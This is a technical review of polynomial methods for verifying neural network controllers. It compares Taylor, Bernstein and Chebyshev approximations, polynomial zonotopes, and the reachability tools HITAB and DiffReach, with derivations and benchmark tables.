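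Bern-IBP bounds the range of a network's output but does not preserve the output's dependence on the state. A tool like POLAR, applied to a network with Bernstein activations, could preserve that dependence and would not have to approximate the activations, because they are already polynomials. The only new errors would come from truncating high-degree terms and from rounding. Khedr and Shoukry did not test this combination.

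### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*RampoNN* (2025) uses the fast range bounds of DeepBern-Nets to guide a search for inputs that make a physical system violate its specification. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) works backwards from a target set of outputs to the inputs that lead there. It returns an inner set of inputs that are guaranteed to reach the target and an outer set that contains every input that does.

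BernBRS keeps some of the dependence on the input by enclosing each activation between two parallel lines. It takes the slope from the activation's values at the ends of the interval, subtracts the line's Bernstein coefficients from those of the activation, and uses the smallest and largest differences as offsets. For x³ + x² − x + 1 on [0, 1], the slope is 1 and the differences are 1, 1/3, 0 and 1, so the function lies between x and x + 1. Halving the interval reduces the band's width to about a quarter. The tool uses this to estimate whether splitting an input or a neuron's range would tighten the bounds more.

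The control example is HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and 6 actions. Its Bernstein controller has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Albool and Shoukry linearised the simulator along recorded runs in which the robot fell, and merged up to 20 control steps, or one second, into a single network with 40 layers. BernBRS then computed which starting states lead to a fall. It leaves out the linearisation error, which a flowpipe tool would add to the remainder, so its results are guaranteed only for the linearised model and not for the original simulator or a real robot.

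## Taylor, Bernstein and Chebyshev polynomials compared on wide input sets

POLAR uses Taylor expansions, which are too inaccurate to be useful on wide input ranges, and Bernstein polynomials, which are comparatively inaccurate on narrow ones. Chebyshev interpolants do well on both. For the sigmoid on [−1.5, 1.5], POLAR's Taylor and Bernstein candidates both need a remainder of about ±0.016, while a cubic interpolant at Chebyshev points has an error of 0.0007.

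Xie and Alanwar measured how much this matters over a whole verification run. They built one tool in two versions that differ only in how they approximate each activation function or other non-polynomial term. One version uses a Taylor polynomial and the other a Chebyshev interpolant of the same degree, each with its own error bound. Both store sets in the same way and use the same time step and the same rules for dropping small terms. If all the equations are polynomials, there is nothing to approximate, and the two versions gave bit-identical results in 280 pairs of such runs.

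### Polynomial zonotopes

The tool stores sets as polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define one as the set of all points

c + Σ (product of powers of α₁, …, α_p) · gᵢ + Σ βⱼ · hⱼ,

where each α and each β takes every value between −1 and 1. The vector c is fixed, and the vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are called generators. An α can appear in many terms and to any power, while each β appears in only one term.

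For example, let a state x range over [−1, 1], and let y be the output of a ReLU neuron with input x. The polynomial (x + 1)²/4 is too high by at most 0.25, so the pair (x, y) always lies in the polynomial zonotope

(0, 0.125) + (1, 0.5)·α + (0, 0.25)·α² + (0, 0.125)·β.

The first coordinate is α, so the set preserves the link between x and y, and β covers the approximation error. To find the range of y, the tool bounds each term separately, using [0, 1] for α², because an even power is never negative, and [−1, 1] for α and β. This gives [−0.5, 1], while the true range is [0, 1].

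Kochdumper and Althoff show that a polynomial zonotope can represent the set described by any Taylor model. The variables of the polynomial become the α's, and the remainder becomes one β for each coordinate. Unlike a Taylor model's remainder, the β generators can point in any direction. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the tool multiplies every generator by that matrix and does not need to enclose the errors in a box. For the linear part of the computation, this has the same effect as POLAR's symbolic remainders. The number of generators grows at each nonlinear step, however, so the tool has to merge the small ones into a box from time to time. A sparse polynomial zonotope stores only the terms that occur. An older format had to store 30 million generators for 20 α's and degree 10, even if all but one were zero.

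In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) applied these sets to neural network controllers in the tool CORA. They replaced each activation function with a quadratic and compared several ways of choosing it. For sigmoid and tanh, a least-squares fit to ten evenly spaced samples usually gave tighter results than a Taylor expansion. They also found their sets tighter than those of Taylor models, which they attributed to the better quadratic and to errors that are not confined to a box. Their comparison changed both the quadratic and the way errors are represented, whereas Xie and Alanwar changed only the polynomial.

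### Chebyshev interpolation

An interpolant of degree N is the polynomial that equals the function at N + 1 chosen points. Runge discovered in 1901 that interpolants through evenly spaced points may diverge exponentially as the degree grows, even for very smooth functions (Trefethen, 2011, *Six Myths of Polynomial Interpolation and Quadrature*). Chebyshev points avoid this by clustering near the ends of the range. They are evenly spaced points on a semicircle above the range, projected straight down onto it.

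For degree 4 on [−4, 4], the five points are 0, ±2.35 and ±3.80. Because of the sigmoid's symmetry, its interpolant has no x² or x⁴ term. The same holds for the Taylor and Bernstein polynomials of degree 4, so all three are cubics:

- Taylor: 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.0208x³, with a largest error of 0.82
- Bernstein: 0.5 + 0.1555x − 0.0022x³, with a largest error of 0.092
- Chebyshev: 0.5 + 0.2066x − 0.0056x³, with a largest error of 0.031

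The Taylor polynomial is almost exact near 0, but its cubic term lowers it to 0.17 at x = 4, where the sigmoid is 0.98. The Bernstein polynomial is exact at both ends and too flat in the middle. The Chebyshev interpolant spreads the error over the range.

The Chebyshev interpolant of degree N comes close to the best polynomial of that degree, which is much harder to compute. According to Trefethen, the interpolant's error is at most 2 + (2/π)·ln(N + 1) times the smallest possible error. This bound is a factor of 3.0 at degree 4, and the actual factor is usually smaller.

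Earlier work on other rigorous computations, such as *Chebyshev Interpolation Polynomial-based Tools for Rigorous Computing*, had already used Chebyshev interpolants instead of Taylor expansions. Xie and Alanwar believe they are the first to combine Chebyshev interpolants with polynomial zonotopes for reachability.

The interpolant still needs a proven remainder. Xie and Alanwar compute several valid bounds and keep the smallest. One of them resembles the Lagrange remainder of a Taylor expansion. If w is half the width of the range and M is the largest absolute value of the (N + 1)th derivative on it, the error is at most

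M · wᴺ⁺¹ / ((N + 1)! · 2ᴺ).

The error bound for degree-N interpolation at Chebyshev points is 2ᴺ times smaller than the corresponding Taylor bound, only because of where the points lie. At degree 4 it is 16 times smaller, on both narrow and wide ranges.

### Why a higher Taylor degree can make things worse

In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) had already reported that the remainders of Taylor models become very large on wide input domains. They attributed this to the high power of the width in the error formula and to crude interval bounds on the derivatives, but even a perfect error bound would not solve the problem.

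The sigmoid is smooth for all real numbers, but its Taylor series at 0 diverges for real x with |x| > π, or about 3.14. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularity in the complex plane. For complex z, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) becomes infinite wherever e⁻ᶻ = −1, and the nearest such points to 0 are iπ and −iπ.

One can see this by writing the sigmoid as a sum with one term for each pair of singularities:

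σ(x) = 1/2 + 2x/(x² + π²) + 2x/(x² + 9π²) + …

Expanding the first fraction in powers of x gives a geometric series in which each term is −(x/π)² times the one before. The terms shrink if |x| is below π and grow if it is above. Cutting the series off at an even degree N leaves an error at x = w of

(2w/π²) · (w/π)ᴺ / (1 + (w/π)²),

plus small contributions from the other fractions. For w = 4 this is about 0.31 · 1.27ᴺ, so the error grows by 62 per cent with every two degrees. For w = π, it stays near 0.32 however high the degree. On [−4, 4], the best Taylor polynomial is the one of degree 0, the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.48 at the ends. That amounts to bounding the sigmoid by its output range.

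Xie and Alanwar prove a general version. Suppose a function's nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles (points near which it grows as 1/z does near z = 0) at distance d from the centre of the range, one above the real line and one below. Let tol be the largest error the user accepts.

- A Taylor polynomial of high degree N can meet the tolerance only if w is at most about d · tol^(1/N). For any tolerance below 1, this limit approaches d from below as N grows.
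- A Chebyshev interpolant can meet the tolerance for every w. For wide ranges, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

The proof of the first part uses the fact that a valid remainder is at least as large as the true error. The nearest pair of singularities adds an error term that grows like (w/d)ᴺ⁺¹, and the terms from more distant singularities grow more slowly. For a sigmoid range centred on 0, the nearest pair's term reaches its full size at the ends of the range. For other centres it oscillates and may vanish there, so Xie and Alanwar show that it has at least about 1/N of its full size somewhere nearby. Requiring the term to be below the tolerance and solving for w gives the limit.

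For the second part, the relevant region is an ellipse instead of a disc. The convergence of a Taylor series requires a disc around the centre that covers the whole range and contains no singularity. As the range widens, the disc grows taller too, until it reaches the singularities. Chebyshev interpolation needs only an ellipse whose foci are the two ends of the range, and such an ellipse can be long and flat. Let ρ be the sum of its two semi-axes, divided by w. If the function is bounded by M inside the ellipse, the interpolation error is at most

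4M / ((ρ − 1) · ρᴺ).

For singularities directly above and below the centre, ρ can take any value up to d/w + √(1 + (d/w)²). This limit is greater than 1 for every w, so the error always falls as the degree grows. On [−4, 4] the limit is 2.06, so each additional degree roughly halves the error.

The calculated limits agree well with measurements. For the sigmoid and a tolerance of one millionth, the Taylor version reached a half-width of 0.22 at degree 4, 1.42 at degree 16 and 2.4 at degree 48. The Chebyshev version reached about 2.7 at degree 16, passed π at around degree 20 and reached 5.7 at degree 48. The ellipse bound with ρ = 1.44 would allow a half-width of 7.2 at degree 48. The tool may fall short of this because it tries only a fixed list of values for ρ.

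### Steeper activations

The Taylor series of the sigmoid σ(x/τ) around 0 converges only for |x| < πτ, because the function's nearest singularities are at distance πτ from 0. Halving τ makes the sigmoid steeper and halves this range. Large weights have the same effect, so the limit for σ(5x) is about 0.63. For tanh(x), the limit is π/2, or about 1.57.

If the range is centred at m instead of 0, the distance to the nearest singularity is √(m² + π²τ²). The limit is therefore tightest when the range is centred on the point where the neuron switches from low to high. For an ordinary sigmoid on [1, 5], the nearest singularities are 4.34 from the centre, so the Taylor series about the centre converges on the whole range. On [−4, 4], the nearest singularities are only 3.14 from the centre, so the series about that centre does not converge near the ends of the range.

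### How fast each error falls

The table below gives the largest errors of the three polynomials for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]. The figures are from Xie and Alanwar, except for the Taylor error at degree 16, which follows from the formula above.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.035 | 0.0000059 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
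| 64 | 1,600,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The Chebyshev error at degree 64 comes from the computer's rounding, not the polynomial. The other errors are those of the polynomials themselves, so a tool's proven remainders would be somewhat larger.

In Xie and Alanwar's figures, the Bernstein error roughly halves each time the degree doubles, so the four doublings from degree 4 to degree 64 together gain about one digit of accuracy. They write, however, that each doubling gains one digit.

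They also give the wrong rate of convergence for Lipschitz functions. The rate they state, 1/N, is for functions with a continuous second derivative. It follows from Voronovskaya's theorem of 1932, for which *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (2016) gives a probabilistic proof. On [0, 1], N times the error at a point t approaches t(1 − t)·f″(t)/2. The error therefore cannot fall faster than 1/N, however smooth the function is, unless it is a straight line. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the theorem gives an error of about 0.7/N. A Bernstein polynomial would need a degree of roughly 120,000 to match the Chebyshev interpolant of degree 16.

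For functions that are merely Lipschitz, the guaranteed rate is 1/√N, as in ReachNN's a priori bound. *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (2021) proves the same bound for equal degrees on the unit box, and *Bernstein approximation and beyond* (2023) credits the one-dimensional error formula to Kac. The rate cannot be improved in general, because the error at the ReLU's kink falls like 1/√N.

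| Function on the range | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, singularities further from the centre than w | falls exponentially | falls like 1/N | falls exponentially |
| Smooth, singularities off the real line but closer than w | grows exponentially | falls like 1/N | falls exponentially |
| ReLU, with zero inside the range | not available | falls like 1/√N | falls like 1/N |

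The last Chebyshev entry follows from a result that Trefethen quotes for functions whose derivative has bounded variation. The ReLU's kink lies on the real line inside the range, so no ellipse around the range can avoid it and the exponential convergence is lost. The result suggests that Chebyshev interpolation should still help with ReLU networks in principle. On [−1, 1], the degree-4 interpolant stays within 0.062 of the ReLU, while POLAR-Express needs a remainder of ±0.094 at that degree. But Xie and Alanwar found no benefit in practice. The two versions of their tool did equally well on a benchmark with a ReLU controller, and the Chebyshev version was somewhat worse on single ReLU layers.

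### The closed-loop tests

For the closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar treat the plant as a discrete-time system in which each step is one step of the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. A proof therefore applies to this numerical scheme, not to the differential equation it approximates. To cover the real plant, the tool would also have to bound the scheme's error, which is proportional to the fifth power of the step size, and enclose the states between steps. Validated integrators can do both. The omission affects the two versions equally, but it prevents a direct comparison with the results of POLAR or Verisig 2.0.

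The first tests used four published benchmarks with their original initial sets: TORA with its sigmoid and its tanh controller, the adaptive cruise controller, and plant 1 from the ReachNN experiments with its sigmoid controller. Both versions proved all four properties, and the computed sets agreed to eight significant digits. The initial sets are so small that each neuron's inputs vary little. If a sigmoid's input stays within 0.05 of zero, the degree-4 Taylor remainder is below one billionth, so reducing it 16-fold makes no visible difference.

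The Taylor and Chebyshev versions differ only when the initial set is much larger than the published one. With TORA's sigmoid controller, the degree-4 Taylor version could complete all ten control steps from a box up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the degree-4 Chebyshev version from a box up to 102 times as wide. Raising the Taylor degree to 8 did not increase its limit. With the tanh controller, the limits were 108 times the published width for Taylor and 181 times for Chebyshev.

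The failure builds up over several steps. In a run with the sigmoid controller and a box 82 times the published size, the Taylor set was at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev set through step 5. It was 1.7 times as wide at step 7 and 3.6 times as wide at step 9, and at step 10 its width jumped to 196. The Chebyshev set was never wider than 16.

TORA's published safety property requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2, so a width of 16 is of little use for proving it. The limits of 76 and 102 show only when the computation breaks down. Xie and Alanwar also measured the largest initial set for which the tool could prove that the state stays between −R and R. For R up to 2.5, which includes the published property, the two versions handled equally wide sets, because the true trajectories already nearly fill the allowed range. The versions differed from R = 4, and at R = 48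 the Chebyshev version could handle a set at least 1.30 times as wide with the sigmoid controller and at least 1.56 times as wide with the tanh controller.

The gain is smaller on the other systems. The table gives the width of the largest initial set the Chebyshev version can handle, divided by the width for the Taylor version, with both at degree 4.

| System | Function to approximate | Chebyshev width ÷ Taylor width |
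|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh controllers | sigmoid, tanh | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²) | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with damping set by a steep sigmoid | sigmoid | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control, tanh controller | tanh | 1.05 |
| Orbit in a plane | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | none (polynomial) | 1.00 |

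The ties and near-ties fit the theory. The sine has no singularities, and Xie and Alanwar prove that for such functions the ratio for a single approximation is at most 2. For x^(−3/2), the singularity lies on the real line outside the range, so a disc around the centre can cover the range without reaching the singularity.

Even a small gain can determine whether a proof succeeds. For the two damped oscillators, Xie and Alanwar chose initial sets between the two limits and tried to prove that the state stays within 3.2 of zero for 100 steps and ends within 0.5. With the Taylor version, the error grew out of control after 17 and 21 steps, and the result was UNKNOWN. The Chebyshev version proved both properties.

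These tests did not include a Bernstein version. Accuracy alone does not settle where it would rank, as POLAR's comparison of remainders after composition showed, although the scalar table might suggest second place. On [−4, 4], if interval arithmetic bounds the linear and cubic terms separately, a small incoming error of ±r becomes about ±1.25r with the degree-4 Taylor polynomial, ±0.47r with the Chebyshev polynomial and ±0.26r with the Bernstein polynomial. The Bernstein polynomial has three times the Chebyshev polynomial's error in fitting the sigmoid but passes on only about half as much of the incoming error. By this estimate, it would give the narrower total remainder if the incoming error exceeded roughly 0.28. That would be a very loose enclosure, so Chebyshev should usually do better, but only a closed-loop test could confirm this.

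### Why the gain is so small

Xie and Alanwar attribute the small gains to how their tool passes the set from one step to the next. At every step it encloses part of the set in a box, which produces the wrapping effect. Both versions use the same boxing method, and no choice of polynomial can overcome the limit this method sets. On the oscillator with the steep sigmoid, both versions hit the same limit from degree 8 upwards. Simulations showed that the true set was never wider than 1 and eventually shrank to a point, but both computed sets exploded once the box reached a width of about 1.

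They had also predicted that a steeper sigmoid would widen the gap between the versions by bringing the singularities closer. The gap did not widen, because the limit from re-boxing fell almost as fast as the distance to the singularities.

Xie and Alanwar illustrate the loss from re-boxing by contrasting the gain of 7 to 22 per cent on the pendulum and the two damped oscillators with the factor of 16 by which Chebyshev points reduce the error bound at degree 4. This overstates the loss, because the gain is in width and the factor of 16 is in error. On narrow ranges, the error grows with the fifth power of the width, so an error bound 16 times smaller allows a range only 1.74 times as wide. Re-boxing still accounts for much of the difference between 1.74 and 1.22, the largest gain in width, but not for the factor of 13 between 16 and 1.22.

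The proposed remedy is to store the set in rotated coordinates between steps, using the same QR factorisation as Verisig 2.0's preconditioning. In POLAR's quadrotor experiment, too, better handling of errors from earlier steps helped far more than a better choice of polynomial.

The comparison also depends on how tight the error bounds are. In Xie and Alanwar's first experiments, the Chebyshev version handled sets 33 to 38 per cent wider than the Taylor version did. They then found that their Taylor remainders for sigmoids were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors. After they tightened these remainders, the Chebyshev advantage fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, so more than a third of the original advantage, and possibly most of it, had come from a loose bound on the Taylor error. The final Taylor version is a fairly strong baseline. On the pendulum, it could handle initial sets 1.4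 to 2.2 times as large as those JuliaReach's Taylor model tool could handle, although that tool solves the harder, continuous-time problem.

The gap also shrinks as errors pass through several layers. For single random layers of 16 tanh neurons, the Taylor output range was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev range when the neurons' inputs varied by ±0.5, 3.1 times at ±2 and 46 times at ±6. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. These figures come from a version without the common safeguard of replacing a neuron's polynomial with its exact output range when the polynomial is worse. The safeguard would hide much of the single-layer gap, but it discards the relationships between neurons.

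### Splitting the initial set instead

When a Taylor analysis fails on a large set, users normally split the set into pieces. Smaller pieces produce narrower ranges at each neuron, which can bring those ranges within the distance where the Taylor series converges.

Xie and Alanwar tested this on the oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²). Whenever a run failed, the tool cut the set in half along its widest side and tried both halves. On a set just small enough for the Chebyshev version to handle whole, the Taylor version needed two pieces. On two larger sets, the Taylor version needed three and four pieces, and the Chebyshev version needed two and three. Covering a set with k pieces takes 2k − 1 runs, including the failed ones, so the Taylor version needed 3, 1.7 and 1.4 times as many runs on the three sets. Failed runs can stop early, and on the first set the Taylor version took only twice as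 long in total.

The oscillator is a mild test because it has only two state variables. If a set is too wide in every direction, halving each side gives 2ⁿ pieces for n variables, which is 16 for TORA and 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12 states. On these larger systems, a polynomial that avoids even one round of splitting could save far more time than it does on the oscillator.

When Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials give nearly equal results, splitting the input set is the better use of extra time. Xie and Alanwar trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons to classify points in a plane. For each point on a grid, the tool tried to prove that the predicted class is the same everywhere in a small box around the point. With boxes extending 0.12 in each direction, the Taylor version failed on 24.7 per cent of the plane and the Chebyshev version on 23.6 per cent. Splitting each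 box in two reduced the Taylor version's failures to 22.1 per cent, and splitting it in four reduced them to 20.8 per cent. With boxes extending 0.18, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials made more difference, reducing failures from 46.5 to 39.6 per cent without any splitting.

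## Low-degree Taylor bounds designed for speed

Splitting a set into many pieces is practical only if the tool can analyse each piece quickly. Two methods from May 2026 use polynomials of degree 1 or 2 for this reason. HITAB, by Entesari and Fazlyab, expands the whole network to second order around the centre of each piece and keeps splitting until the bound is accurate enough. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) introduced DiffReach, which stores every set as a Taylor model of the same small size so that a GPU can process many sets at once.

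### Three bounds from one point

HITAB computes an upper bound on a function f over a ball of radius r around a point c. In a control loop, f is typically the next state measured along some direction. The tool computes the value of f at c, its gradient ∇f(c) (the vector of first derivatives) and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). It then has three upper bounds to choose from:

- zeroth order: f(c) + L₀·r
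- first order: f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·r + L₁·r²/2
- second order: f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·r + λ·r²/2 + L₂·r³/6

L₀, L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants of f, its gradient and its Hessian. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. Each bound replaces a worst-case constant with the actual derivative at c and adds a new worst-case term with a higher power of r.

The first-order bound is at least as tight as the zeroth-order one if

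r ≤ 2(L₀ − ‖∇f(c)‖)/L₁,

and the second-order bound is at least as tight as the first-order one if

r ≤ 3(L₁ − λ)/L₂.

HITAB uses the smallest of the three, which takes almost no extra time because the second-order calculation already produces everything the other two need.

For example, a single tanh neuron has constants L₀ = 1, L₁ = 0.77 and L₂ = 2. At c = −1, the slope is 0.42 and the second derivative is 0.64, so the first-order bound is tighter than the zeroth-order one when r < 1.51, and the second-order bound is tighter than the first-order one when r < 0.195. The table shows how far each bound exceeds the true maximum.

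| Radius | Zeroth order | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.00055 | 0.00023 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0067 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 3.3 |

For a real network, the tool has only upper bounds on the constants, and the thresholds depend on how tight those bounds are. If its value for L₂ were ten times too large, the second-order bound would be useful only below r = 0.0195.

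The second-order formula is also looser than its cubic remainder alone would make it, because it maximises each term separately. At c = 1 the second derivative of tanh is −0.64, which should lower the bound, but the formula sets λ to 0. At r = 0.1 the overestimate is 0.0034, about 15 times as large as at c = −1. With several inputs, the bound is loose for the same reason if the gradient and the strongest curvature point in different directions. In these cases the overestimate shrinks only with r², like that of the first-order bound. Entesari and Fazlyab tried maximising the whole expression numerically, but found the gain modest for the extra computation.

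For a box, the formulas set r to the distance from the centre to a corner. For a six-dimensional cube, r is 2.4 times the half-width, so the cubic term is about 15 times as large as for a ball that just fits inside. On long, thin boxes, the printed quadratic term can be up to n times larger than necessary, where n is the number of inputs, so the second-order bound may be looser than the first-order one however small the box is. Taking the smaller of that term and λ·r²/2 would fix this.

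### Bounding the third derivative

The difficult constant is L₂, which limits the third derivatives of the whole network. Entesari and Fazlyab bound it one layer at a time, using the chain rule. If h is the output of the layers so far and g is the next neuron, then with a single variable the third derivative of g(h(x)) is

g‴·(h′)³ + 3·g″·h′·h″ + g′·h‴.

The tool replaces every factor with an upper bound on its absolute value. The bounds for h come from the previous layer, and those for g come from the weights and the first three derivatives of the activation function. The general version replaces the factors with norms of vectors and matrices and sums the last term over the neurons of the previous layer.

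Consider a chain of tanh neurons, each of which multiplies its input by 2. After one neuron, the bounds on the three derivatives are 2, 3.08 and 16. After two, the bound on the third derivative is

16·2³ + 3·3.08·2·3.08 + 2·16 ≈ 217,

and the actual third derivative reaches 160 at x = 0. After three neurons, the bound is about 2,140. So even where the bound is fairly tight, L₂ grows quickly with depth.

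The tool also needs L₀ and L₁ for every layer. In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) developed the first-order version of the method and a better way of computing L₀, called local LipLT. They write each activation function as a straight line plus a residual, with half the steepest slope assigned to the line. The lines combine exactly with the weight matrices, so only the residuals need the loose product of norms. In the earlier example of two layers that stretch different coordinates, the product of norms is 9 and the true constant is 0.3. With tanh neurons between the layers, the new bound is ½·9 + ½·0.3 = 4.65, and much of the looseness remains.

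### The six-state quadrotor

The main test for both papers is a quadrotor with six state variables. Its tanh controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, and it imitates a model predictive controller that steers around two spherical obstacles. The analysis covers ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The plant is linear and runs in discrete time, so its equations add nothing to the second or third derivatives.

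At each step, the tool encloses the next states in a rotated box. To place each face, it maximises the next state in the direction perpendicular to that face, over the current set. It repeatedly splits the piece of the current set with the largest upper bound until the gap between the upper and lower bounds is below a tolerance. The tolerance therefore fixes the tightness, and the methods differ only in the number of pieces and the time they need. In the table, LipLT and LipSDP are the methods used to bound the network's Lipschitz constant.

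| Bound | Results from | Pieces, tolerance 0.01 | Time (s) | Pieces, tolerance 0.001 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth order, LipSDP | Sharifi and Fazlyab | 4.89 million | 679 | – | – |
| First order, LipLT | Sharifi and Fazlyab | 930,000 | 375 | 1.7 million | 663 |
| First order, LipSDP | Sharifi and Fazlyab | 460,000 | 181 | 1.1 million | 455 |
| First order, LipLT | Entesari and Fazlyab | 908,000 | 320 | 1.61 million | 555 |
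| HITAB, LipLT | Entesari and Fazlyab | 120,000 | 109 | 435,000 | 531 |

At the coarser tolerance, the first-order method needed 7.6 times as many pieces as HITAB and took 2.9 times as long. At the finer tolerance, it needed 3.7 times as many pieces, but HITAB took only 4 per cent less time, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. HITAB spent about 2.6 times as long on each piece as the first-order method at the coarser tolerance and 3.6 times as long at the finer one, because it also has to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue.

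Second-order information should help more at a finer tolerance, because the pieces are smaller. Maximising the terms separately may explain why the advantage did not grow, but not why it halved.

A better Lipschitz constant helped about as much as a higher order. Switching from LipLT to LipSDP halved the first-order method's time at the coarser tolerance, although computing LipSDP took 7.4 seconds. At the finer tolerance, the first-order method with LipSDP took 455 seconds, less than HITAB took with LipLT. The two papers' timings are not exactly comparable, but the first-order baseline ran faster in the later paper, so adjusting for this would favour LipSDP further. HITAB could also use LipSDP, but Entesari and Fazlyab did not test that combination.

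The zeroth-order baseline, ReachLipBnB, exceeded its limit of 20,000 active pieces in the obstacle-avoidance test, so its run time of 679 seconds may not be for a complete analysis. The first-order method proved that the quadrotor avoids both obstacles.

Sharifi and Fazlyab also compared their method with the layer-by-layer Taylor models of Verisig 2.0, on small random tanh networks with two inputs. Their method took 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds with one, two and three hidden layers, while the Taylor models took 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13 seconds. Their method's sets were tight in all three cases, but the constants grew with depth, and larger constants required more pieces. HITAB has the same weakness, though it should need fewer pieces.

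### Taylor models of fixed size

DiffReach keeps the Taylor model and limits its polynomial to one of two forms:

c + Az + I, or c + Az + B·τ·z + I.

Here z contains the n scaled state variables and the time τ, c is a vector, A and B are matrices with n rows and n + 1 columns, and I is the remainder. With 12 state variables, the larger form takes about 350 numbers, while polynomials of degree 3 take up to 6,720 coefficients. With 72 state variables, the figures are about 10,700 and 5 million. Because the arrays never change shape, the program can compile the computation once and run it on a batch of sets.

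The matrix B is small, but it can greatly reduce the remainder. Take the rotating system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, with both starting values between −1 and 1. After a short time τ, x is approximately x₀ + τy₀ − τ²x₀/2. The purely linear form cannot represent the product τy₀, so the product goes into the remainder and adds ±0.02 for a time step of 0.02. The larger form, which includes B, keeps the product, and at the end of the step, when τ is fixed, it becomes a linear term in y₀. Only the last term, whose magnitude is at most 0.0002, enters the remainder.

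Products of two state variables always go into the remainder. If x and y each vary by ±0.05, the product xy adds ±0.0025. If they each vary by ±0.2, it adds ±0.04. A degree-2 polynomial would represent xy exactly.

### The network and the plant

At the start of a control step, the state is a Taylor model c + Az + r, where r is an unknown error in I. DiffReach treats r as an additional set of inputs and applies CROWN to the network as a function of z and r. Because the upper and lower bounds share a slope, the output has the form

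b + Pz + Qr + J,

where J is the new approximation error. It keeps Pz, so the control input remains linked to the initial state, and converts Qr to an interval. The state and the control input then carry the same old error r as if it were two unrelated errors, which was the problem with the toy controller's remainder.

DiffReach uses the same Picard iteration as Flow* for the plant, but reduces the result to the fixed form after each round. Between time steps, it rescales the variables and stores recent errors as symbolic remainders. If the system is discrete-time and the plant model is a neural network, it needs only CROWN.

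POLAR composes the incoming Taylor model with each neuron's polynomial. Shen and Chou wrongly include it when they argue that earlier combinations of Taylor models and network bounds usually convert the Taylor model to an interval before the network analysis.

### Speed and tightness

Shen and Chou first tested DiffReach on an RTX 4090 graphics card, using a random network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons as a discrete-time plant, over ten steps and 128 initial sets. DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as applying CROWN to all the steps together, but its sets were slightly larger. For a quadrotor in continuous time, they compared it with *immrax*, an interval tool that Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) built for GPUs. *immrax* was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger and became infinite in up to 95 per cent of cases.

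For a swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, DiffReach took 0.20 seconds to cover 100 time steps, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The position ranges it computed for the swarm were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true overestimate is no larger than this.

An arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The table gives the range of positions of the arm's tip after 100 steps.

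| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| DiffReach, whole set | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The GPU took only seven times as long to analyse 512 pieces as to analyse one, but the sets were still about 1.5 times as wide as the simulated ones. The tool narrows each piece only in the directions it splits, and 512 pieces are enough to halve only nine of the 40 dimensions.

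Shen and Chou did not compare DiffReach with Flow*, POLAR, CROWN-Reach or any other tool that uses higher-degree Taylor models. The nearest available comparison is with POLAR-Express, which took 198 seconds on one processor thread for the plant part of its 12-state quadrotor, about 1,400 times DiffReach's 0.14 seconds. The comparison is rough because the horizons, initial sets and hardware all differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

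There is even less evidence on tightness. In POLAR's quadrotor experiment, with an initial radius of 0.1 and symbolic remainders, lowering the degree from 3 to 2 made the remainder ten times as wide. DiffReach's form lies between degree 1 and degree 2, so a higher-degree tool would probably give much tighter results on a set of that size.

### Using gradients in training and planning

Every step of DiffReach is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in a network's weights or in a planned action would change the size of the computed set. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* had already used differentiable reachability in a controller's training loss. Shen and Chou extend the idea to learned models of the plant and to planning while the robot moves.

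The training loss adds a penalty, log(1 + V), to the usual prediction or tracking error, where V is the sum of the computed set's widths over all state variables and time steps. The logarithm keeps a few very large sets from dominating the gradient. Training starts with single-step predictions and wide initial boxes, then lengthens the horizon while narrowing the boxes. Across 1,000 random initial sets, the resulting networks predicted or tracked slightly less accurately than ordinary ones, but their computed sets were much smaller.

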